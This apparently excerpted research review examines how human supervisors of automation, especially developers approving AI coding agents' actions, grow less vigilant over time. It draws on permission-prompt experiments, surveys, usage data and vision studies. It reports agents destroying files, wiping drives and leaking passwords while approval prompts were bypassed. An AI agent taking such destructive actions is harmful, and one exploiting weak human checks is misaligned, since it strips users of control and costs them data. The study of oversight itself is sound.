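Anthropic's result also doesn't show what kind of lapse occurred. Habituation is the most natural explanation, because the testers had seen many similar prompts and the agent stopped and waited for each answer. But Anthropic sorted the results by number of prompts, which rises with time on task, so a vigilance decrement or ordinary tiredness could have contributed. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, and without that false alarm rate, nobody can tell whether they had become more reluctant to refuse or had stopped reading.

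Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The numbers are still worth considering, but the missing details matter more because the only account comes from the company that sells the product.

### Developers describe familiar prompts

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they check agents less carefully over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. One worried quite a bit about permissions at first, but then noticed that the agent kept "asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. A third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose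 of working faster.

The researchers then ran a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. About a third, 36 people, said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The question didn't specify a period, and "after a while" could mean 40 minutes or four months, so these answers are consistent with a decline within a session but can't establish one.

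Developers also check less for reasons other than habituation to familiar prompts. In the survey, about 32 percent said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which could be complacency or a sensible adjustment. Others blamed deadlines. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, check that the result worked and ship it. With that deadline, they would have skipped the review even at the start of the day, before their vigilance had time to decline.

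Experience can also make people more careful. One practitioner became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Habituation would do little harm if developers relaxed only on harmless requests, and many believe they do. In the survey, 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Anthropic's testers, however, mostly approved a command that was both dangerous and unexpected. They were different people in a different setting, but this result is a good reason not to assume that the survey respondents check as carefully as they say.

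About 70 percent of survey respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but people can't easily report what they failed to notice. A developer who skimmed past a risky command without consequences has no memory of making a mistake. Salerno and colleagues think the share who have become less careful is probably higher than the survey suggests.

### From the first session to the 750th

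Usage records are better suited to measuring changes over months because they don't depend on memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. It measured how often users ran the agent with every action approved automatically, and how often they interrupted it during a turn, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

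People who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5 percent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

The first increase probably reflects growing trust for some users, but it may also reflect who reached 750 sessions. The published results run only to February 2026, so those users must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted automatic approval from the beginning. If so, average use of automatic approval would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits, because lighter users never got that far. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session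 to their 750th.

Anthropic also points out that manual approval was the default. Some users may have trusted the agent all along and taken a few weeks to find or change the setting.

Anthropic's researchers favour the view that experienced users oversee agents differently rather than less closely. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The researchers argue that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. Among the company's own employees, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

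The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate per turn depends on how long turns last. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long, the rate would rise from 5 percent to nearly 10 even if they were no more likely to interrupt in any given minute. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Most interruptions also don't seem to be last-second rescues. The researchers had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many.

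With automatic approval, the developer also has to watch a moving log instead of answering prompts. Watching the log is the part of the job most like Mackworth's clock, and developers seldom do it. A developer who interrupts can usually stop an agent that is slowly building the wrong feature, but is unlikely to stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second.

Individual turns are usually too short for a developer's vigilance to decline while watching one. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. At the January 2026 peak, about one in a thousand turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Watching one of those from start to finish would be similar to a simulator drive, but few developers are likely to do it.

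Many users have gone further and turned off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows every Python script in practice allows almost anything, because a script can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts.

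Setting a rule like this is a single decision that removes a check for months, not a decline in attention. The decision may still be complacent, but counts of settings and interruptions can't show whether it is, because they don't measure how often the agent does serious harm.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers about both of these checks between August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of 583 submissions, they kept 203 after removing duplicates, bots, hurried answers and other unusable responses. They asked how often respondents approved agent actions without close review, covering seven types of action such as running destructive commands, reading secret files or connecting to the internet.

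Of the 203 developers, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of these seven types without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent, for reading secrets and other sensitive files, to 36 percent, for using the internet and outside services. The overall figure is higher because it includes developers who often did this for only one type.

Some developers were probably lax about several types. If each developer had a 21 percent chance of being lax about each type, independently of the others, about 81 percent of developers would be lax about at least one. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that much of the unchecked approval came from the same people.

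Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

A command can do damage that never appears in the code. For example, an agent can write a correct function but send a password to the wrong server while doing so, and a developer who reads every changed line will find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues found, however, that people who inspected the line-by-line changes were less likely to allow four of the riskier types of action. They suggest that a list of changes gives developers something concrete to check, whereas with a command they have to predict what it will do.

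Developers who knew about the risks didn't check agents more closely. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers who hear about the most incidents may also give agents the most work, in ways the adjustment didn't capture. That seems much more likely than reading about incidents making people careless.

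These figures can't show a change over time. The survey recorded each person's habits only once, so a developer who now approves commands without reading them may have developed the habit gradually or may have done it since the first day. Comparing new and experienced users in the same survey wouldn't answer the question, because people who started using agents two years ago learned on less reliable tools and differ in other ways from people who started last month.

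Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a reported habit, not necessarily a mistake, because it can be reasonable for familiar, low-risk actions. For example, an agent may connect to the internet only to look up a page of documentation.

The survey is better evidence that reviewing has become hard work. Just over half of the developers found large changes spread across many files difficult to review, and 69 percent agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. One said that moving from writing code to reviewing it had changed how tiredness feels "over a long work week". The volume of work is a separate problem from declining attention, and it could explain all of these findings on its own.

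### When unchecked actions destroy files

If developers check too little, some should lose work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Actual harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness.

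In the severe cases, agents wiped entire drives, overwrote source files and leaked passwords. Of the cases where it was clear from the report whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved a permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, which developers call "YOLO mode", and so saw no prompt. Most of the 105 involved people choosing not to check rather than checking carelessly, often because checking would have meant answering hundreds of prompts per session.

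In 31 reports, some of which also belong to the first group, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Even an attentive developer would probably have approved it, so better vigilance wouldn't have helped much in those cases.

The 80 reports make up 28 percent of the total. Whether that share is high depends on how common automatic approval is. In Anthropic's later figures, about a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with the prompts bypassed. If the same was true across all agents and for the whole period, such sessions would produce about a quarter of the reports even if automatic approval added no risk. The two figures cover different products and dates, so comparing them doesn't show that automatic approval is safe either. To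 measure the risk, a researcher would need to know how many sessions of each kind ended without damage.

The collection also over-represents damage that people noticed. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83 percent of users noticed the harm immediately, 10 percent noticed it later and 8 percent never did. Security researchers reported the cases in the last group, which mostly involved secretly stolen passwords. Ordinary developers can't post about leaks they don't know about, so the true share of unnoticed harm could be much larger.

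### What a proper time-on-task experiment would involve

Wu and colleagues end their survey with hypotheses for other researchers to test. One is that developers review approval requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Anthropic's experiment comes close to a controlled test of this hypothesis, but whether it is one depends on how the researchers chose when to present the dangerous command.

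With random placement, researchers would need about 105 people in an early group and 105 in a late one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 17 to 5 percent. A driving experiment needs far fewer people, because a driver can meet dozens of hazards in 40 minutes without finding it strange. But a developer who has just caught an agent trying to erase a database will read the next few prompts very carefully, so each person provides only one good measurement.

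The experiment should also separate the effect of time from the effect of the number of prompts. One group could answer 10 prompts in an hour and another 60, with the dangerous command last for both. If the second group did worse, repetition would be the more likely cause. If both groups did equally badly, and worse than people tested in the first few minutes, time would be the more likely cause. The researchers would also need to record how often people refused harmless requests, to distinguish more careful reading from a general tendency to say no.

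Studies of code review need a different design because developers decide how long to look. If a reviewer misses an error in the last of ten files, they may have grown tired, or that file may have been the hardest. Researchers could plant the same error in the same file and show that file first to half the reviewers and last to the other half. They would need to count the errors reviewers find, not time how long they look. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

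## Are rare failures missed more often?

People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. Studies have found this in searches of still pictures and in clips of real traffic, though some studies of medical images found no effect. Someone who supervises a dependable machine will therefore probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes than someone who supervises an unreliable one. The number of missed mistakes is usually still lower, because the dependable machine makes far fewer.

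### Prevalence, event rate and reliability

Prevalence is the share of inspected events that are real failures, and event rate is how fast the events come. In the foggy simulator drive that Greenlee's team ran, prevalence stayed at about one dangerous vehicle in 19 when the event rate doubled.

Reliability is the share of a machine's work that it does correctly. If a developer inspected everything an agent did, the prevalence of failures would equal the agent's failure rate, but the settings usually determine which actions the developer sees. For example, an agent that gets 10 of 10,000 actions wrong is 99.9 percent reliable. If the developer sees permission prompts for 200 of those actions, including 8 of the wrong ones, the prevalence among the prompts is 4 percent, or 40 times the agent's failure rate.

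A prevalence effect differs from a vigilance decrement because it doesn't depend on how long the watch has lasted. However, people can learn over the course of a watch that signals are rare, and this can contribute to a decrement.

### Looking for a tool in a cluttered picture

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

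Classic vigilance experiments had already suggested that people miss rare signals more often, but those signals were brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that someone screening an image can keep looking until they choose to move on. Having plenty of time to look, as a code reviewer does, may therefore not prevent the effect.

Wolfe and colleagues attributed the misses to early quitting. After a long run of pictures with no tool, people answer "no" faster and faster, until they abandon a search in less time than it usually takes to find a tool. Eye movements fit this account. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare.

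The other main explanation is a stricter criterion, which fits the fall in false alarms when targets are rare.

### Did people really fail to see the tool?

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these people had noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. They had 20 young adults search for a tool in 1,400 pictures, each showing 3 to 18 objects. Ten of the adults could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

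| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The prevalence effect was as large as in the original study for the group without the extra key, but was no longer statistically significant for the group with it. Before corrections, the group with the key had missed 27 percent of the rarest tools, much like the other group, so they must have noticed most of their mistakes almost immediately.

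Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct themselves. Their study, with ten people in each group, was too small to support that conclusion, and the rise in misses from 4 to 10 percent may be real. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, prevalence still affected errors even when people could correct their answers.

Without corrections, the false alarm rate fell from 0.70 percent when tools were common to 0.06 percent when they were rarest. Putting the average hit and false alarm rates into the signal detection formulas gives a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4 as tools become rarer. These figures suggest that people became much more reluctant to say "tool" but no worse at recognising one. The calculation is rough because the lowest rate comes from only about six false alarms,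 and it doesn't show whether people wanted more evidence or just pressed "no" too quickly.

Speed is probably part of the problem. People answered 231 milliseconds faster leading up to a rare tool they missed than to one they found. But Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which people's miss rates stayed relatively high even though Wolfe's team penalised them for answering too fast. If ending searches early were the whole explanation, slowing people down should have helped more.

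Two recent studies offer other explanations. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10 or 50 percent of displays contained a target, and attributed most misses to wandering attention. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* uses moving displays and attributes the effect to how strongly an object must register before a person acts on it. Moving displays are closer to a road or a scrolling log, where the viewer can't end the search by pressing a key.

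It matters a great deal whether a supervisor can still correct a decision after making it. A reviewer who realises that a line of code looked wrong can scroll back to it, but a developer who understands a command only after approving it may already have lost files.

### Studies that found no effect

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that people, including novices, did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since people made few errors overall. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They suggest that X-ray readers, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, have less reason to answer "no" in rapid succession.

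*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites other studies that did find the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Expertise therefore doesn't reliably remove the effect, although a slower pace and an easier task may both reduce it.

### Rare hazards on the road

In Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe's *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022), licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In four of the five experiments, hazards appeared in 50 percent of the clips in one session and 4 percent in another. Drivers missed about twice as large a share of the hazards in the 4 percent session.

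Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, tested whether rarity also makes people miss very dangerous hazards by combining these results with danger ratings that 48 other drivers had given the same clips. People missed fewer of the more dangerous hazards. But in the main experiment, where they learned after each clip whether they had been right, rarity still raised the miss rate by 12 percentage points for the most dangerous quarter of hazards, compared with 32 points for the least dangerous quarter.

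The 12-point rise is smaller but still serious. People rarely missed the most dangerous hazards when these were common, so the share they missed at least doubled. The danger score at which drivers called a clip a hazard half the time also rose by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the fifth experiment, hazards appeared in either 10 percent or 1 percent of clips. The researchers told half of the 32 drivers about the prevalence effect beforehand, but knowing about it made no difference. When hazards were rare, a clip again had to be more dangerous before drivers called it a hazard, but the rise in misses was statistically clear in only one of the four danger groups. Each driver saw only about six hazards in the rare session, so the estimates for each group are very uncertain.

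The experiments show that rarity reduces detection of real road hazards, but they don't measure how often a driver supervising a partly automated car on a commute would miss one. These drivers judged separate clips instead of supervising a car, and even a 1 percent rate is far higher than the rate at which a decent partly automated car should make dangerous mistakes.

### A common failure can hide a rare one

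One type of failure can be very rare even when failures overall are common. *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a driving simulator study of 40 adults by Vanessa Beanland and her colleagues. Half of the drivers met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met the reverse. Drivers more often missed whichever vehicle was rare.

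The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a much larger difference in data from a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole gap.

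A developer who corrects an agent's variable names ten times a day may therefore be no better at noticing when the agent copies a password into a public file.

### Reliable automation in a flight simulator

In these searches people looked for the target themselves, but with automation they can leave the job to the machine. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested what happens when they do, in two experiments with 40 people in all. In the first, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges.

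An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the first experiment in more detail. The 24 participants completed four 30-minute sessions, with sixteen malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The automation normally corrected the malfunctions, but when it failed to, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key.

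For some participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14, leaving two for the participant to catch, or nine, leaving seven. For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants with variable automation soon caught over 80 percent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while those with constant automation did much worse. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

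Surprisingly, people detected malfunctions equally poorly under constant automation whether it left them two per block or seven. This suggests that they became inattentive because the automation's behaviour never changed, not because it rarely failed. But if the researchers divided people evenly, only about six worked with each constant level of reliability, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real difference. The automation was also far less reliable than anything a company should sell, since even the better version missed one malfunction in eight.

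In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Since they could see the malfunctions, the poor performance in the first experiment must have depended on having other tasks.

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman moved closer to real supervision by giving each person a single automation failure, either early or late in a 30-minute session. Fewer people detected the failure when it came late, and doing several tasks at once also made people more likely to miss a failure. Like Anthropic's test with one dangerous command, the study is limited because it compares different people.

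It also can't show why people missed the late failure. Someone who meets the failure in minute 25 is more tired from watching than someone who meets it in minute 5, but has also seen the automation work perfectly for longer and so trusts it more. To separate the two effects, researchers could have one group watch faultless automation for 20 minutes while another does an equally dull task without it, then give both groups the same failure.

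### When is a better machine with a worse supervisor safer?

A supervisor who misses a larger share of failures can still let fewer through if the agent fails less often. Suppose an agent fails in 100 of 10,000 actions and its supervisor catches 80 percent of the failures, so 20 go undetected. A better agent fails in only 10 of 10,000 actions, but its supervisor has become less attentive and catches 40 percent. The second supervisor is three times as likely to miss any given failure, but only 6 go undetected.

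In general, if the machine takes N actions, a share p of them are failures, and the supervisor misses a share m of the failures, then

undetected failures = N × p × m

For the same number of actions, the better machine leaves fewer undetected failures when p₂m₂ < p₁m₁, or

p₁/p₂ > m₂/m₁

The number of missed failures falls only if failures drop by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. Here failures fell by a factor of 10 and the miss rate rose by a factor of 3, from 20 to 60 percent. The break-even point is about 33 failures. If the better agent had failed 40 times, its supervisor would have missed 24 failures, more than the original 20.

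The miss rate also cannot exceed 100 percent, so a supervisor who starts by missing 20 percent of failures can become at most five times as likely to miss one. If the machine's failures fall by more than a factor of five, fewer will go unnoticed even if the supervisor stops watching. With a smaller improvement, more could go unnoticed. In the flight simulation, the worse automation left seven malfunctions per block and the better automation left two. Someone who caught 80 percent of the seven would miss 1.4 per block, while someone who ignored the better automation would miss two.

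The search experiments satisfy the condition comfortably:

| Study | Change in prevalence | Targets became rarer by a factor of | Miss rate rose by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% to 1% | 50 | 4.3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% to 2% | 25 | 3.1 |
| Kosovicheva and colleagues | 50% to 4% | 12.5 | About 2 |

In Wolfe's experiment, 10,000 pictures at the higher prevalence would produce about 350 missed tools, and 10,000 at the lower prevalence about 30.

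The baggage game comes closest to an exception. In 10,000 bags, an item that appeared in exactly 1 percent would turn up 100 times, and players who caught 92 percent would miss it 8 times. An item that appeared in 0.15 percent would turn up 15 times, and players who caught 27 percent would miss it 11 times. But these are different items, and most were not exactly at the 1 percent or 0.15 percent limit, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one item became rarer.

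The condition also assumes that both agents do the same amount of work, but people will probably give the more reliable agent more to do. In the example, the better agent leaves 6 undetected failures in 10,000 actions, so it would leave 30 in 50,000.

Severity can reverse the result even when the workload stays the same. Suppose 95 of the first agent's 100 failures each take an hour to repair and the other 5 each take 100 hours. Its developers then remove 90 of the minor failures but none of the serious ones, perhaps because they have seen the minor ones often enough to fix them. As before, the first supervisor misses 20 percent of failures and the second misses 60 percent.

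| | Minor failures missed | Serious failures missed | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 19 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 119 |
| Better agent | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 303 |

The number of undetected failures falls from 20 to 6, but the damage more than doubles. Serious failures are as common and as harmful as before, but the supervisor who used to catch most of them now checks less carefully. A company should therefore apply the condition separately to each serious type of failure, since the overall failure rate can improve only because minor failures have become rarer.

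The example assumes that the supervisor misses minor and serious failures equally often. In practice people probably notice serious ones more often, as the drivers watching clips did, which would reduce the damage. But those drivers still missed more of the most dangerous hazards when hazards were rare, so this protects only partially.

### Is it a mistake to check a reliable machine less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. A person watching several things can't look at all of them at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. In their view, people are complacent only if they check a machine less often than they should. To show that, researchers have to work out how often people should check it, not just count the failures they miss.

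The objection applies well to the flight simulation. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but also to catch whatever the automation missed. A participant who rarely looked at the gauges could reasonably claim to have followed the first instruction.

The same data give good reason to doubt that the constant group sensibly put its attention elsewhere. Both groups received the same instructions, and the automation left each an average of 4.5 malfunctions per block to catch, yet the variable group caught far more of them. If the constant group had shifted its attention to the other tasks, it should have steered or managed fuel better, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either task. The constant group seems to have checked less and gained nothing from it, although with 24 people a small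 gain could have gone unnoticed.

In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This accepts part of the objection, because it treats complacency as a way of dividing attention. Judging whether people divide it badly still requires the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for.

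*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models how best to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation by rating the efficiency of each strategy. According to the model, the best way to check the automated task is the same however reliable the automation is. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others did, which supports Parasuraman's side. But they became more efficient over time, whereas people who were growing complacent should have become less efficient.

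A simplified calculation shows how the best rate of checking can be the same whether automation fails rarely or often. An uncorrected malfunction in the 1992 experiment lasted ten seconds. With two malfunctions per ten minutes, about one glance in 30 would find one in progress, and with seven, about one in nine. If catching a malfunction is worth the effort of 50 glances, looking is worthwhile in both cases. The best interval between glances is then ten seconds in both, because looking more often would catch nothing extra and looking less often would miss some malfunctions. If a catch is worth only 20 glances, the person with the more reliable automation should stop looking altogether. The right amount of checking therefore depends heavily on how serious a missed failure is.

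The same reasoning applies to a developer. Suppose reading an approval prompt properly takes ten seconds and catches 80 percent of dangerous requests, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer spends about three and a half hours reading for every dangerous request caught. That time is well spent if the agent can delete customer records, but not if it is working on a disposable prototype.

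Moray and Inagaki are therefore right that a missed failure, or a habit of checking less, doesn't prove that anyone has made a mistake. But their argument applies to supervisors who know roughly how often the machine fails, and few do. A developer who has seen 1,000 harmless requests in a row can only be fairly sure that fewer than about one in 330 is dangerous. At that rate, the developer would spend about 70 minutes reading prompts for each dangerous request caught, so skipping them is clearly sensible only if a typical mistake would take less time than that to repair.

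Drivers have a much weaker case for checking less, because watching the road has little downside for them except boredom, and looking at a phone for several seconds can kill someone. That person may be outside the car and have gained nothing from the driver looking away.

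## Does too little or too much work cause more lapses?

Both too little and too much work can cause lapses. A supervisor with too little to do, like most drivers on a quiet motorway, may get sleepy or start thinking about something else. When there is too much to inspect, the supervisor can't give each item enough attention. Developers can face both problems within an hour, if they wait for a single agent and then have four finished tasks to review at once.

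### Why a dull job can be hard work

Workload can mean how many things a person has to do, or how much effort it takes to do them. According to Grier (2003), researchers traditionally saw vigilance tasks as tedious but undemanding, and blamed the decline on low arousal. Later researchers had observers rate their perceived workload on a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, and the scores were high. Observers found it a substantial mental burden to keep looking for something that rarely appeared.

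High workload scores make it hard to argue that people miss signals simply because the task takes no effort. But the scores don't prove that the effort causes the misses. Someone who has been bored for 40 minutes may rate the task as demanding because it was unpleasant to stick with.

Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee found in 2019 that automation reduced the workload drivers reported, but that monitoring the automation put a higher cognitive load on them than driving manually. Underload and depletion theories may therefore each describe part of the job of supervising a car.

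### Pace and memory

According to *The effect of event rate on sustained attention and stress states* (2002), a Texas Tech University thesis, the meta-analysis by See and colleagues also linked the loss of sensitivity to features of the task. These were the event rate, whether the observer had to compare each event with something held in memory, and whether the signal was sensory, like a brighter light, or cognitive, like a particular pair of digits.

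A high event rate leaves less time for each event, and comparing from memory adds to the mental workload. For example, developers reviewing a change to a function must remember what the old version did unless they can see both versions side by side.

In 1988 Gluckman, Dember and Warm had people do two vigilance tasks at once. Doing both reduced sensitivity more when one task relied on memory, and most when both did. Later studies didn't always confirm Parasuraman's stronger claim that sensitivity declines only when a task combines memory with a fast pace.

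The meta-analysis compares different experiments, which may differ in more than pace. They may also differ in prevalence, the share of events that are signals. If 12 of 600 events an hour are signals, prevalence is 2 percent. If the pace doubles to 1,200 events an hour and the number of signals stays the same, prevalence falls to 1 percent, and people may miss more signals because they are rarer. The 356-person preprint is another reason to doubt the effect of pace, because it found no loss of sensitivity at a fast pace.

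In their 2019 study of simulated driving in fog, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton avoided the prevalence problem by keeping the share of dangerous vehicles the same at both event rates. Rice University, where DeLucia works, reported that drivers detected, at best, close to 88 percent of hazards in the first ten minutes, and that accuracy dropped by "between 7 and 21 percent" over the 40-minute drive.

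The university doesn't say whether these are percentage points or shares of the starting rate, but the difference is small for a group that started at 88 percent. A drop of 21 points would leave 67 percent, and a drop of 21 percent would leave about 70. More importantly, it doesn't say which conditions produced the smallest and largest drops, so the range alone can't show that the harder conditions caused the steeper declines.

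Greenlee told KTTZ that the high attentional demands of the task caused the decline. To support that claim, detection would have to fall faster in a harder task, not just be lower throughout. Suppose drivers' detection rates fall from 88 to 78 percent in an easy condition and from 78 to 68 percent in a hard one. The hard condition is more dangerous, but the decline is the same in both, so the extra demand can't have caused it.

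DeLucia suggested that people may get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. That explanation fits a commute better than this experiment, because the participants knew that spotting the dangerous vehicles was their job and had no reason to leave it to the car.

*Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, found a much smaller effect of time on task. Drivers' response times to hazards rose slightly over time with partial automation and stayed about the same in manual driving, but neither time nor automation had an overall effect. The researchers suggest that manual driving kept attention steady because it was more engaging. If so, the slight slowing with automation would be an effect of too little work. Manual drivers' lane position, however, became less steady as the drive went on.

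### Sleepiness on a test track

Signs of low demand are clearer when the driver doesn't have to watch the road at all. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) put 23 people with no experience of automated vehicles in a prototype based on a Volkswagen Golf. The car followed a two-kilometre loop on a test track in Stuttgart at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves. Each person had three 17-minute rides, in varying order: one driving, one supervising the car at Level 2, and one riding in it at Level 3.

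Participants reported a lower workload in the Level 3 ride than in either of the others. They also felt sleepier than when driving, by an average of 0.8 points on the same kind of sleepiness scale that Waymo uses. In the Level 3 ride, scalp electrodes at the front of the head also recorded more alpha waves, which tend to increase with fatigue, and fewer theta waves, which tend to increase with mental workload. Both differences were small to moderate.

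The abstract says that people were also sleepier at Level 3 than at Level 2, but the paper reports a clear difference only between Level 3 and manual driving. The Level 2 ride didn't differ clearly from manual driving on any measure. The Utah study of 71 drivers on real motorways also found no meaningful difference between the two. Having to supervise the car constantly may keep a person awake, at least for 17 minutes.

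Level 3 drivers don't have to watch for hazards, but they must be able to take over when the car requests it, and drowsiness could impair that ability. Figalová and colleagues didn't include any takeover requests, so they don't know whether the sleepier participants would have taken longer or made more mistakes. Real Level 3 drivers may also read or watch something, which could keep them awake but leave them less aware of the traffic when a request comes.

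The study compared whole rides, so it can't show when passive fatigue set in. The difference could have begun in minute 4 or minute 14. An onset at about 15 minutes is plausible, given how early detection falls in the laboratory, but sleepiness may not follow the same timetable.

Real drives can be far longer, with far less for the driver to do. In a 2019 analysis of one advanced partly automated car, Corcoran and colleagues found that drivers had to interact with it only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two to four hours at 65 mph.

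### Twice as many changes to review

Software teams have the opposite problem when agents write code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the project.

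Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. More developers were also contributing, so the total rose to 3.1 times the early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If those that reached a reviewer grew at the same rate, each reviewer had about three and a half times as many lines to read.

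| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests with human review fell from 89 to 68 percent while the total more than tripled, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in the early period, 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none.

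The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, both before and after. The number of silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepts the change without writing anything, roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and clicked "approve" on the rest. Some may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, particularly if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems. As with approval prompts, the records don't show whether an approval followed a careful reading.

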